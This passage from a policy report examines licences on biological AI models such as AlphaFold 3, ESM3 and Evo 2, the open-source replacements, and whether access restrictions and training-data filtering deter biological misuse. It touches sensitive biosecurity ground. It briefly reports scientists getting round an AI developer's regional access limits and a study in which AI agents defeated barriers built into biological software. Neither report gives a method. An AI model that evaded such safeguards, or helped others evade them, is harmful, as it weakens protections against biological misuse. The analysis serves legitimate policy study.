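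The company would be easy to find and could afford to pay. A court could order it to stop using the weights and to pay damages based partly on what Google charges companies for cloud access. It is much less clear what would happen to a drug the company had already designed with the model. A judge might hesitate to block a useful medicine because of a file that somebody copied years earlier. But even a small doubt about the rights to a valuable drug could put off investors, and paying Google for access would cost very little by comparison. The company would therefore have good reason to settle, or to avoid the leaked file in the first place.

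If the recipient is an anonymous individual, Google's legal claims are no stronger. The individual has not accepted the non-commercial terms or the prohibited use policy, so even a perfectly drafted ban on harmful use would not bind them contractually.

Google would also be much less likely to discover the breach. Someone working alone has no colleagues to report them and no investors asking about licences, and may never publish anything. If the file later appeared online, the identifier would point to the researcher, who might know the recipient only by a username. An American court can order a website to reveal what it knows about a user, but the website may have only a false name and a disposable email address. The recipient may also live in a country whose courts would not help.

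If Google did find the individual, it could obtain a court order to delete the weights, but it would have no reliable way to check that every copy was gone. Damages would be pointless if the person had no money. If Google suspected that the person was planning to hurt people, it would do better to call the police, who can search a home and seize a computer without proving that anyone accepted a licence.

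## How open-source machine learning communities responded

After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without releasing its code, some scientists protested publicly, others trained their own models to replace it, and many accepted its terms of use.

### The protest over AlphaFold 3

Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that within an hour of publication structural and chemical biologists were exchanging many emails asking how DeepMind could make claims that nobody else could test or reproduce. Two days later Macinchem (2024), a chemistry blog, made the same complaint, noting that DeepMind had published the source code of AlphaFold 2. It suggested that working with Isomorphic Labs had changed the company's policy.

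On 14 May, Wankowicz and nine colleagues sent a letter to *Nature*, which had published the AlphaFold 3 paper. They "were disappointed with the lack of code, or even executables", according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). An executable is a program that people can run without seeing how it works, so they were complaining that DeepMind had not met even a fairly low standard of openness. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* also described how other scientists had extended AlphaFold 2's open code into new methods. More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed the letter.

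Much of the anger was directed at *Nature*. The ASBMB essay argued that the journal should hold large companies to the same standards as everyone else. DeepMind, it argued, should have posted the paper as a preprint until it was ready to release everything needed to reproduce the results, or written a blog post, as OpenAI did for its video generator Sora. On this view, a company may keep a model closed, but a leading journal should not then publish it as ordinary science. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest to reporters that biosecurity and ethical concerns explained the missing code.

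DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and did so in November 2024. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* links the reversal to the petition. The protesters had mainly wanted to test the model and build on it. The November release let academics do both but didn't help companies.

People disagreed about whether to call the release open source. Tom Goddard, who works on the molecular graphics program ChimeraX, told its users about the release the same day in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024). He copied a *Nature* headline that called AlphaFold 3 "now open source", and added that it was for non-commercial use only and that users had to apply for the weights. *Nature* apparently changed the headline later, because the version of the story that Human Progress reposted says "now more open".

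ESM3 seems to have caused much less protest, perhaps because EvolutionaryScale published the weights of its small model at launch and academics could start testing it at once. The clearest public reaction to its licence came when the licence was dropped. Tamarind Bio's *ESMFold2 and ESM-C* calls the 2026 release of those models "a meaningful moment for the field", partly because of the MIT licence. The company had an obvious interest, since it runs biological models for paying customers and the first ESM3 licence did not allow anyone to offer the model's outputs as a service.

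### Why non-commercial weights are not open source

Most programmers take their definition of open source from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves software licences. Its definition forbids licences that restrict anyone from using a program "in a specific field of endeavor". *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives business and genetic research as examples of uses that a licence may not exclude. The organisation says it wants commercial users to join the community, and that the rule exists mainly to stop "license traps" that would keep them out.

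A non-commercial licence therefore does not meet the open-source definition, however generous its terms for academics. An open-source licence must also let people give the software away, and must give each recipient the same rights without a further agreement. The AlphaFold 3 weights don't meet these requirements either, because Google forbids sharing them outside the user's organisation and requires every organisation to apply separately.

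Behavioural-use clauses also fail the rule against restricting fields of endeavour, because weapons research counts as one. This is the main reason many open-source developers do not accept OpenRAIL licences. The rule also excludes terms that few people would object to. A licence may remind users that export law applies to them, but it may not impose that restriction itself. NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement of April 2026 would probably fail for this reason, because its only remaining rule about use is to obey export, trade and sanctions law.

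The original definition deals with software, where the source code is what a programmer needs in order to change the program. Weights are different. Someone who has them can fine-tune the model but cannot tell how the developer made it. The Open Source Initiative therefore published a separate Open Source AI Definition in late 2024. To meet it, a developer must let people use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and must provide three things:

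- the weights
- the complete code for training and running the system
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The Open Source Initiative requires a complete description of the training data, including how the developer selected and filtered it, but the developer does not have to publish all the data.

Non-commercial weights also fail this definition, because users must be free to use the system for any purpose. They must also be able to do so "without having to ask for permission", so Google's request form for AlphaFold 3 would be a problem even if Google approved every company that applied. The definition also requires the training code, which Google has not published, although AlphaFold 3's prediction code is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Evo 2 comes much closer to meeting the definition, because Arc Institute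 released its weights, training code and data. Arc left out hazardous data, but the definition allows developers to filter data as long as they explain how.

The definition leaves open whether anyone can own weights. The Open Source Initiative says weights may be free "by their nature" or may need a licence or other legal instrument, and it expects the law to become clearer. InfoQ (2024) quoted Yann Dietrich as saying that developers can release data and weights under approved "terms" that need not be licences.

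### The European Union's exemption

The definition of open source has legal consequences in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on developers of general-purpose models but exempts open-source models from some of these duties. A developer that qualifies does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk".

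The European Commission (2025) explained how it interprets these rules in guidelines that July. A licence does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial or research use, or if it forbids users to distribute the model. The developer also may not make money from access, and the Commission says this rules out giving academics free use while charging companies. Google offers AlphaGenome on those terms, as EvolutionaryScale did with the larger ESM C models.

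The Commission agrees with the Open Source Initiative about commercial use but is more flexible about safety. A licence may restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restriction must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not discriminate unfairly. The Commission added this allowance after consulting on a draft, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. A precise ban on making biological weapons would probably qualify. Google's ban on "dangerous" activities is less likely to, because Google does not define the term.

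| Condition on the weights | Open Source Initiative | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial use only | Not open source | Does not qualify |
| No sharing with others | Not open source | Does not qualify |
| No use for biological weapons | Not open source | Can qualify if the ban is proportionate |
| Identity check before download | Conflicts with use without permission | Can qualify as a reasonable security measure |
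| Modified versions must keep the same terms | Allowed | Allowed |

The Commission allows identity checks only narrowly. It treats requiring personal data for access as a way of making money, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. EvolutionaryScale asked users on the ESM3 download form how they had heard about the model, a question unrelated to security. The form could therefore have disqualified ESM3 from the exemption even if the licence had been permissive.

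The exemption will rarely matter to biologists, because most of their models are probably not general-purpose models. To meet the Commission's main test, a model must have been trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and be able to either generate language or make images or video from text. EvolutionaryScale used about 10²⁴ operations to train ESM3, well over the threshold, but built the model to generate proteins. The Commission's examples of models outside the rules also include one trained only to simulate physical systems. TxGemma is the most likely exception, because it writes text and began as a general language model.

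The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In biology, the guidelines may mainly affect what companies call "open source". Both the Open Source Initiative and the European Commission now reject the use of that term for non-commercial weights.

### What a replacement team has to build

A reimplementation is a model that another team builds and trains independently to match a published one, and releases under a licence it chooses. The team needs neither the original weights nor the developer's permission. Reimplementing a model like AlphaFold 3 has four main parts.

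The team first rebuilds the network from the published description. AlphaFold 3 compares a protein with related sequences from other organisms, lined up position by position, to identify which parts evolution has conserved. It passes its intermediate results through the network several times to refine them. The final stage, diffusion, starts with atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into a plausible structure, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. A published description of these steps can omit small choices that affect accuracy.

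The team then needs training data. Developers usually supplement the experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank with structures predicted by an existing model. Google's terms prohibit training on AlphaFold 3's predictions, but not AlphaFold 2's. The model card for Biohub's *ESMFold2* lists the AlphaFold database as one of its two sources of training data. Google's earlier openness has therefore helped other developers compete with its later, restricted model.

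The third part is the training program, which Google has not published for AlphaFold 3. It sets the order of the training data, the penalties for mistakes, and how the work is divided among many chips. The last part is computing power, both for the final training run and for the failed attempts before it.

### From OpenFold to the replacements for AlphaFold 3

OpenFold, the first major reimplementation, was a response to AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had released without its training code. When the OpenFold team published its own trained weights in June 2022, companies were already allowed to use AlphaFold 2's weights, so they no longer needed a replacement just to run the model.

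OpenFold remained useful because people could retrain it. *El Agente Fármaco* (2026), a paper about an AI agent for drug discovery, says OpenFold reproduces AlphaFold 2's core design but is easier to inspect, extend and train in new ways. *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction* (2025) used OpenFold to investigate how much each part of the network contributes to the result. Researchers can't do that kind of work properly if they can only send requests to a website.

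AlphaFold 3 left a bigger gap because nobody outside Google could download any version of it for six months. The Chinese technology company Baidu released an alternative, HelixFold3, in August 2024, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had released Protenix by November. At first, all three developers followed Google's policy and restricted the downloadable versions to non-commercial use, although companies could use Chai-1 free on a website. Chai Discovery and ByteDance later switched to Apache 2.0.

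Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a permissive licence from the start. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) says the dispute over AlphaFold 3 spurred its development. The Boltz-1 preprint appeared on 20 November 2024, nine days after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and weights, so the team must have done most of the work while AlphaFold 3 was still available only through a website. Boltz-1 remained useful after Google's release to academics because it was open to drug companies, which still could not use AlphaFold 3's weights.

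The OpenFold team took longer. Voss (2026), in *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design*, dates OpenFold3 to October 2025, almost a year and a half after the AlphaFold 3 paper. By then the Boltz team had released a second model, which also predicts how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein.

More open models followed in 2026. Biohub's ESMFold2 handles the same broad range of molecules as AlphaFold 3, but it relies on a protein language model and is not a direct copy. Aureka (2026), a drug-discovery company with offices in California and Shanghai, released OpenDDE in July. The name, short for Open Drug Discovery Engine, closely resembles that of IsoDDE, the unreleased system that Isomorphic Labs had announced five months earlier. Toolome's *OpenDDE* lists the code under Apache 2.0 and describes the release as a preview. OpenBind-0 came out in August, and Colbert (2026)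 describes it as fully open source in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*.

The table counts calendar months from May 2024, when the AlphaFold 3 paper appeared. The dates of the first few replacements are approximate.

| Model | Developer | Release | Months after the paper | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | 3 | Non-commercial at release |
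| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 | Non-commercial at release, later Apache 2.0 |
| AlphaFold 3 (download) | Google DeepMind | November 2024 | 6 | Non-commercial at release; code now Apache 2.0 |
| Protenix | ByteDance | By November 2024 | 6 | Non-commercial at release, later Apache 2.0 |
| Boltz-1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | November 2024 | 6 | MIT |
| Boltz-2 | Boltz team and Recursion | June 2025 | 13 | MIT |
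| OpenFold3 | OpenFold Consortium | October 2025 | 17 | Apache 2.0 |
| ESMFold2 | Biohub | May 2026 | 24 | MIT |
| OpenDDE | Aureka | July 2026 | 26 | Apache 2.0 for the code |
| OpenBind-0 | OpenBind | August 2026 | 27 | Open source |

Academics had a downloadable alternative after about three months and companies had one within about six, but Google's restrictions lasted much longer.

### How well the replacements work

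Developers usually compare these models on experimental structures that were not in the training data. For drug discovery, a common test is whether the model puts a small molecule in the right place on a protein. In the PoseBusters benchmark, a prediction normally passes if the molecule is within two ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of its true position. Chai Discovery reported in 2024 that Chai-1 passed 77% of the time, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. The benchmark has only a few hundred structures, so the two models differed by a handful of predictions, which is too few to show that Chai-1 was better.

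Biohub reports that ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 on pairs of proteins and on antibodies bound to their targets in FoldBench, a benchmark that covers several kinds of molecular complex. For two proteins bound together, the main measure is how often the predicted contact surface is close enough to the real one. Biohub reports that ESMFold2 also matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 on Runs N' Poses, which tests whether models can place small molecules in complexes unlike those they trained on. Both models' training data stops at September 2021, so ESMFold2 did not benefit from newer experimental structures.

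Biohub also says ESMFold2 does much better with more computing time per prediction, especially on antibodies. Comparison results can therefore depend on how many attempts each model gets, and a developer testing its own model has an incentive to choose settings that favour it.

*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* concludes that AlphaFold 3 still predicts protein structure better than the Boltz models developed to replace it, but that Boltz has features that make it more useful in other ways. A chemist ranking a thousand possible drugs may prefer a slightly less accurate structure with an estimate of how tightly each molecule binds.

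Public benchmarks also become less reliable as they age, because new models can train on the answers or on very similar structures. Along with its model, OpenBind released 717 new structures of proteins bound to small molecules, which Colbert says are meant for evaluating predictions of such structures.

The open models have largely caught up with AlphaFold 3 for many purposes. They may not have caught up with Isomorphic Labs' IsoDDE.

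### Who paid for the replacements

Drug companies had the most to gain from an open alternative, because Google's terms barred them from using the AlphaFold 3 weights. They all need a structure predictor, so they can share the cost of building one and still compete over the medicines they make with it.

OpenFold works on this principle. Drug and biotechnology companies pay to join its consortium. According to Science News, Woody Sherman, who chairs its executive committee, is also the founder and chief innovation officer of Psivant Therapeutics, a drug company in Boston. Recursion, another drug-discovery company, supplied computing power for Boltz-2.

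Technology companies had other motives. Baidu and ByteDance paid their own researchers, and ByteDance has continued to invest in the field. *SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes another structure predictor, which ByteDance staff built with help from interns, some from Chinese universities. NVIDIA sells the chips that most of these models run on, so it benefits when more people use the models. It hosts OpenFold3 and Boltz-2 for customers, and its engineers developed Fold-CP, a way of dividing one very large prediction among several chips. *Fold-CP* (2026) demonstrates the method on the Boltz models and acknowledges scientific feedback from three partner companies, including Rezo Therapeutics.

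Public money paid for some of the research related to the models. The US National Science Foundation supported the study of OpenFold's components, and a national programme provided the computers. The British government backs OpenBind, whose new structures would be expensive for a university laboratory to produce alone.

Boltz began as a free academic project and is now a company. Its open models have had more than five million downloads and reached about 100,000 scientists, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026), an article aimed at investors. Researchers at Pfizer, GSK, Takeda and Bristol Myers Squibb were using the models before the company had a commercial product. In June 2026 Boltz began charging for newer, proprietary models based on usage. In November it raised $110 million from investors led by Bessemer Venture Partners.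 Six of the world's 20 largest drug companies now pay for its platform. Boltz reports that paid use has grown fiftyfold since June but does not disclose its revenue.

Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 remain free for anyone to use, but the team behind them, which did most to give drug companies an open alternative to AlphaFold 3, now keeps its best models closed. Open release brought the team users, which made it attractive to investors, who will expect it to earn money from those users. EvolutionaryScale opened its models only after joining an organisation that did not need the revenue.

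### Researchers who accept the terms

Many scientists use restricted models without complaint. Most academics have no plans to sell anything, and filling in a form is much less trouble than training a replacement. Goddard's message about AlphaFold 3 received no replies on the ChimeraX mailing list, which suggests that the model's conditions did not start an argument there.

Accepting the terms still affects what researchers can publish. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) compared AlphaFold 3's predictions on different kinds of computer chip. The researchers split their material between two public archives. One contains the inputs, under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, and a copy of the code, under the MIT licence. The other contains the predictions and the results derived from them, for non-commercial use only. The researchers also attached Google's notice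 to the paper's tables and figures. A company can therefore use the code commercially but not the measurements of AlphaFold 3, even though these describe a computer's behaviour rather than a potential drug.

*Blitz* (2026) allows a more direct comparison because it used the same method to train faster versions of the diffusion stage in a restricted model, AlphaFold 3, and an open one, Boltz-2. Its researchers are releasing the new Boltz-2 weights openly but withholding the new AlphaFold 3 weights, and anyone who wants to use their AlphaFold 3 code must get the original weights from Google. Other scientists can therefore check and improve the faster Boltz-2 directly, but they would have to repeat the training before they could do the same with AlphaFold 3. If researchers release only the open model's weights often enough, new methods will tend to appear first, or only, for open models.

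Some developers defend partial release as the best available compromise. According to The Decoder, EvolutionaryScale said that experts had tested the open ESM3 model for safety and concluded that the benefits of releasing it outweighed the risks. Academics get a useful model immediately, while the company keeps a product it can sell. Its investors might well have chosen secrecy if the only alternative had been full openness.

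Critics argue that a partly open release mainly helps the company, which gets publicity and unpaid work from academics who find new uses for the model and report its faults, while nobody else may build a business on the result. Some programmers have argued in online discussions that a company should open a model completely or not publish it at all. That rule would serve a university laboratory badly if it only wants to predict a few structures, but it makes more sense for software developers, since a restriction on one component can limit everything they make with it.

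Some advocates of openness also support biosecurity limits. The ASBMB essay called the concern about misuse "understandable" while arguing for the release of AlphaFold 3's code. Biohub went further with a risk assessment for ESMC and ESMFold2 that included tests of whether the models would make people more capable at specific tasks relevant to misuse. It then released the weights under the MIT licence and applied its restrictions only to the hosted platform.

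Biohub's approach is compatible with the open-source definitions, which cover the terms of a release but do not require anyone to release a model. A developer can withhold a model it considers too dangerous, or leave hazardous data out of its training, without breaking any open-source principle. The conflict arises when a developer wants to publish the weights and still choose who may use them. People who put biosecurity first may think controlling who uses the weights is worth losing the open-source label, but they do not need to exclude drug companies as well.

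## Whether the restrictions deter misuse

The argument for restricting a model's weights to prevent harm rests on four premises:

1. The weights would materially help someone to cause harm.
2. That person has no adequate substitute.
3. The restriction would stop, delay or expose them.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost to legitimate research.

If one of these premises is false for a model, the argument fails for that model, although the developer may still have a commercial reason to restrict it. More often, a premise is partly true. For example, a model may help a little, and a request form may deter only some people.

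### How much the weights would help

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a committee of American scientists, considered three harmful uses of AI tools trained on biological data. The committee concluded that existing tools could design toxins and other simple molecules, but that these would probably pose a local threat rather than cause an epidemic. The tools might also predict some features linked to a pathogen's virulence, though scarce data and complex biology made these predictions unreliable. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

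In all three cases the committee expected AI to help mainly with ideas and design. Someone would still have to make the design in a laboratory and test it, and the tools do not necessarily make that easier. Restricting weights affects only the design stage, so it adds the least protection against people who could not do the laboratory work anyway.

Part of this assessment is already out of date, because a tool can now design a virus. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation from the research organisation RAND Europe, describes a demonstration in which researchers used generative models to design complete viral genomes and made working viruses from them. Those viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the demonstration doesn't show that anyone could do the same with a human pathogen.

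More recent judgements still do not call most models dangerous. Steph Guerra, the lead author of RAND's August 2026 report on AI-enabled bioweapons, told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", although capabilities were advancing very fast. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says the risk varies between tools. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concentrates on tools that help to design or optimise biological material or to plan experiments, especially when AI agents operate them, and gives less attention to tools that classify or interpret data.

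By that division, a protein-design model such as ESM3 deserves more scrutiny than AlphaGenome, which interprets DNA. Yet anyone may now use the small ESM3 model under the MIT licence, while AlphaGenome's weights remain closed to companies.

A model's subject can also make it sound more dangerous than it is. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viral proteins that its developers judged to pose little biosecurity risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans.

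Other groups are more worried. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise in which terrorists used AI to cause a pandemic. It reports that technical and counter-terrorism experts found the scenario plausible and wanted action soon, though such an exercise does not measure how much any model would help. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers to misuse the most immediate danger, and attributes them to large language models as well as open-source biological tools.

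The experimental evidence mostly concerns language models. According to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), controlled trials have found that people with modest scientific backgrounds write significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they can use a frontier AI model. Someone with a plan would still have much to do to acquire a weapon, and the trials did not test whether access to the weights of a protein or genome model makes a similar difference.

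The argument that these models would materially help someone misuse biology is weak for most of the models that developers now restrict, and stronger for a minority of design tools. It could become stronger quickly, because an AI agent can operate a specialised model for someone who does not know how to use it.

### Leaving out hazardous data

A developer can also make this premise less true before release through data exclusion, which means leaving hazardous sequences out of the training data so that the model never learns their patterns. Everyone who downloads the weights then gets the same weakened model, regardless of what they intend to do or promised on a form.

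ESM3 and Evo 2 were both trained without certain sequences, but their developers excluded different ones. EvolutionaryScale removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data for the small ESM3 model, along with sequences from select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the American government controls most tightly. Arc Institute removed from Evo 2's data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. It did not exclude viruses that infect only bacteria.

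In both cases, the rationale for leaving out data on dangerous viruses is that most biologists do not work on them. A model that performs poorly on these viruses but well on everything else should therefore be nearly as useful to science and less useful for misuse. This works only if the model does not make up for the missing data with what it learns from other organisms.

The evidence suggests that the restrictions mostly don't deter misuse. A separate safeguard, excluding viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data, weakened Evo 2's modelling of human viruses and its predictions about them, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on the governance of biological models. ESM3's developers found that their filtered model was also substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations on viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins.

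Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested the method more systematically in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on the full set of proteins and others on the same set with various groups of viral proteins removed, then compared models of equal size.

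One test scored how closely each model's predictions about mutations matched laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For the largest models, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and left the score on other proteins almost unchanged. The filter's effect on viral proteins grew with model size. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones.

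However, in a test of how well the models had learned viral sequences, the loss mainly affected human viruses that the researchers had not classed as pathogens of concern. An average over all viruses may therefore overstate the protection against the pathogens of concern.

AISI concludes that the method is effective and selective, but that its effect may not last if someone trains the model further. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes it as slowing or deterring adversaries more than blocking them.

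AISI notes that developers have sometimes cited data exclusion to justify releasing weights openly. This is partly reasonable, because excluding data reduces what a casual user can do with the downloaded model, but it does not show that the release will stay harmless.

### Whether misusers have other options

Refusing someone a model has little effect if they can download another that does the same job. Two surveys give some idea of how often this is possible.

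RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. Their researchers looked for tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They found 1,131 tools, 890 of them in published papers, 196 through suggestions from experts and 45 through targeted searches. They shortlisted 367 that might have advanced capabilities, and picked 57 of these to cover a range of tasks and technical designs. They gave each of the 57 a score that combined how far its capabilities could contribute to misuse with how mature and available it was.

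RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gave 13 of the 57 tools (23%) its highest rating, "Red". Another 15 (26%) were "Amber", meaning they warrant a closer look case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria reports that over 60% of the Red tools were open source, or at least eight of the 13.

A person who could not obtain one advanced tool would often find others that are openly available. But the tools in the top group do different jobs, so one will not always replace another. The researchers chose the 57 tools for their advanced capabilities, so it doesn't follow that 23% of all 1,131 tools are equally worrying. Availability was also part of the assessment, so some tools may have scored higher partly because they were open.

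The supply of tools is also growing, and most of the 57 had appeared within 18 months of the research. Zakaria adds that developers can build many such tools with modest computing power and public data, so a restricted model may soon have equivalents.

*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers a larger sample in less depth. For the study, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, searched academic databases and got roughly 34,000 results. A language model screened the abstracts and then the full papers, and another extracted details such as each biological model's training data, safeguards and availability. The final database has 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024. Epoch AI's staff annotated 72 prominent models by hand and checked every entry that reported a safeguard.

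Epoch AI found documented safeguards, including access restrictions, output filters and data exclusion, for only 3.2% of the models. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models such as GPT-5.2. Among the other models, 1.4%, or about 17, had safeguards, and developers had filtered the training data for roughly six of those. Epoch AI's staff checked the positive entries more thoroughly than the negative ones, so they probably missed a few safeguards, but they would have to have missed hundreds for safeguards to be common.

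| What developers release | Share of the 1,196 models |
|---|---|
| Code for running the model | 58% |
| Training data | 46% |
| Code for training the model | 28% |
| Weights | 23% |
| API access only | 3.8% |

Developers do not necessarily restrict the other 77% of models deliberately when they leave the weights unreleased. An academic group may publish a method and never get round to posting the trained model. If the group has published its training code and data, a skilled person could train the model again.

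Neither the surveys nor public benchmarks show whether the open models are adequate substitutes for a particular restricted one. Open alternatives to AlphaFold 3 appeared within about six months and now match it on many tests, but those tests mostly cover medicines and ordinary proteins. A replacement could match AlphaFold 3 on drug molecules but be better or worse at the task a misuser cares about.

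General-purpose models may also become substitutes for restricted biological models. Axios reported that in August 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, a job for specialised protein-design tools. Anthropic said it had not made this kind of research capability generally available in its most capable model, a choice it could make because it hosts the model.

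### How a substitute shrinks the benefit

Suppose, using invented numbers, 100 people would misuse a model if anyone could download it, and each would get one unit of help from it. The developer adds a gate that turns away 60 of them. If those 60 have no alternative, the gate removes 60 of the 100 units.

Now suppose that everyone whom the gate turns away finds an open model that is 90% as useful for their purpose. Each of them loses only a tenth of a unit, so the gate removes 6 units instead of 60. In general, the share of help that a gate removes is

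*g* × (1 − *a* × *s*)

where *g* is the share of misusers whom the gate turns away, *a* is the share of those people who find the substitute, and *s* is how useful the substitute is compared with the original. In the example, this gives 0.6 × (1 − 1 × 0.9) = 0.06.

| Usefulness of the substitute | Units removed if everyone turned away finds it | Units removed if half of them find it |
|---|---|---|
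| No substitute | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 30 | 45 |
| 90% | 6 | 33 |
| 100% | 0 | 30 |

The gate's effect also depends on when a substitute appears. If the 90% substitute appears after six months and everyone finds it, the gate removes 60 units for the first six months and 6 units after that. Over two years the average is 19.5 units, about a third of the 60 the developer might have expected at the start.

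In the formula, harm is proportional to help, which may be wrong because a harmful project might need a minimum level of capability. If only the restricted model reaches that level, the gate keeps its full benefit, even if the substitute scores almost as well on a benchmark. If both models reach it, the gate does nothing to stop anyone who finds the substitute.

A substitute also makes the restriction less of a burden on honest users, because they can use the substitute too. Drug companies that could not use AlphaFold 3's weights had Boltz-1 within months. Restricting a model may therefore do little harm or good if it has good open alternatives, and the restriction matters most when the model is much better than any alternative.

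### Careless, opportunistic and determined users

Whether a restriction stops anyone depends on how hard they are willing to try.

Careless users, such as the hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories that GovAI calls "gray zone" actors, mean no harm but may cause an accident. GovAI notes that accidents are more frequent than deliberate misuse but usually less severe. These users would probably answer a request form truthfully, so it could usefully include questions about their laboratory or advice on whom to consult. The form for AlphaFold 3 includes neither. Because it requires an organisation, it excludes lone hobbyists but admits badly equipped university laboratories, which may be more dangerous.

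Opportunistic users would misuse a model if it were easy and anonymous, but not if it took much effort or carried much risk. A gate that requires a work email address and marks each file probably discourages some of them. They risk much less by breaking the licence on an anonymous download. They are also the users most likely to settle for a substitute. Someone who gives up at a request form may download another model instead, so a single developer's gate has little effect on them unless comparable models are gated too.

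Determined users will spend months getting around the restrictions and lie if they have to. They may borrow someone else's copy, use several weaker tools, or apply through a real institution. But their resources differ. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), a summary of a policy analysis, a lack of information or materials may stop a lone attacker, but state programmes mostly have to be deterred by other countries. A state can hire biologists and train its own models, so a non-commercial licence would hardly hinder it.

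The National Academies committee considered physical production a significant barrier, so for a lone attacker, controls on materials matter as well as controls on weights. The American government has concentrated its rules on materials. On 5 November 2026 the White House published a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which check the customer and the sequence. The requirement does not apply to people without federal funding.

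A separate policy from July 2026 restricts high-risk laboratory research but mostly does not restrict purely computational work, including model development. American developers therefore decide for themselves who may have their weights, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

Access restrictions can be useful even when people get round them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some working scientists had got round safeguards on its models, including limits on access from certain parts of the world. Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm. If scientists with ordinary motives will evade a regional limit, a determined attacker presumably will too. But Anthropic could discover the evasion because it hosts its models.

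A restriction that cannot stop someone may still delay them. *The time window before biological AI spreads* treats the period before a model becomes widely available as an "embargo window" that needs its own governance, including evaluations of what the model can do. In 2024, for about six months before Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's weights, people could use the model only through a server that refused predictions for certain viral proteins. Six months is long enough for biosecurity specialists to test a model and for DNA suppliers to adjust their screening, but if nobody uses the time, the delay only postpones the risk.

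### What researchers have and have not tested

In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested barriers built into biological software and found them ineffective against current AI agents. The finding may not apply to barriers or agents outside the study.

Research so far has not tested whether licences and request forms deter misuse. Epoch AI counted safeguards but deliberately did not assess whether they work. The Global Risk Index rates tools, not the behaviour of the people who want them. Studies of licences on Hugging Face and GitHub show that restrictions often disappear as people reuse models, but the people in those studies were mostly programmers with no harmful purpose.

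Frosst, Hooker and other researchers (2024) reviewed studies of AI and biological risk and found that the research was at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods. They concluded from the available literature that neither language models nor biological tools posed an immediate risk. Their review gives fair grounds for doubting strong claims of danger in 2024, but it is weak evidence of safety because the literature was so thin. Later trials with language models found an effect that earlier studies had not established.

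Real events are also hard to interpret. If nobody has used a restricted protein model in an attack, the restriction may have prevented one, but it may also be that nobody tried or that the model would not have helped. Serious biological attacks are so rare that even a very effective gate would not visibly reduce their number. When someone abandons a request form halfway through, there is no record of why.

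Developers could gather better evidence without waiting for an attack. They could have testers submit harmless requests with false details and count how many are approved. They could also publish the number of requests they refuse and the reasons. Google's form for AlphaFold 3 would be a good candidate because it produces a record of every request, and those figures would show whether the company has ever refused anyone over safety.

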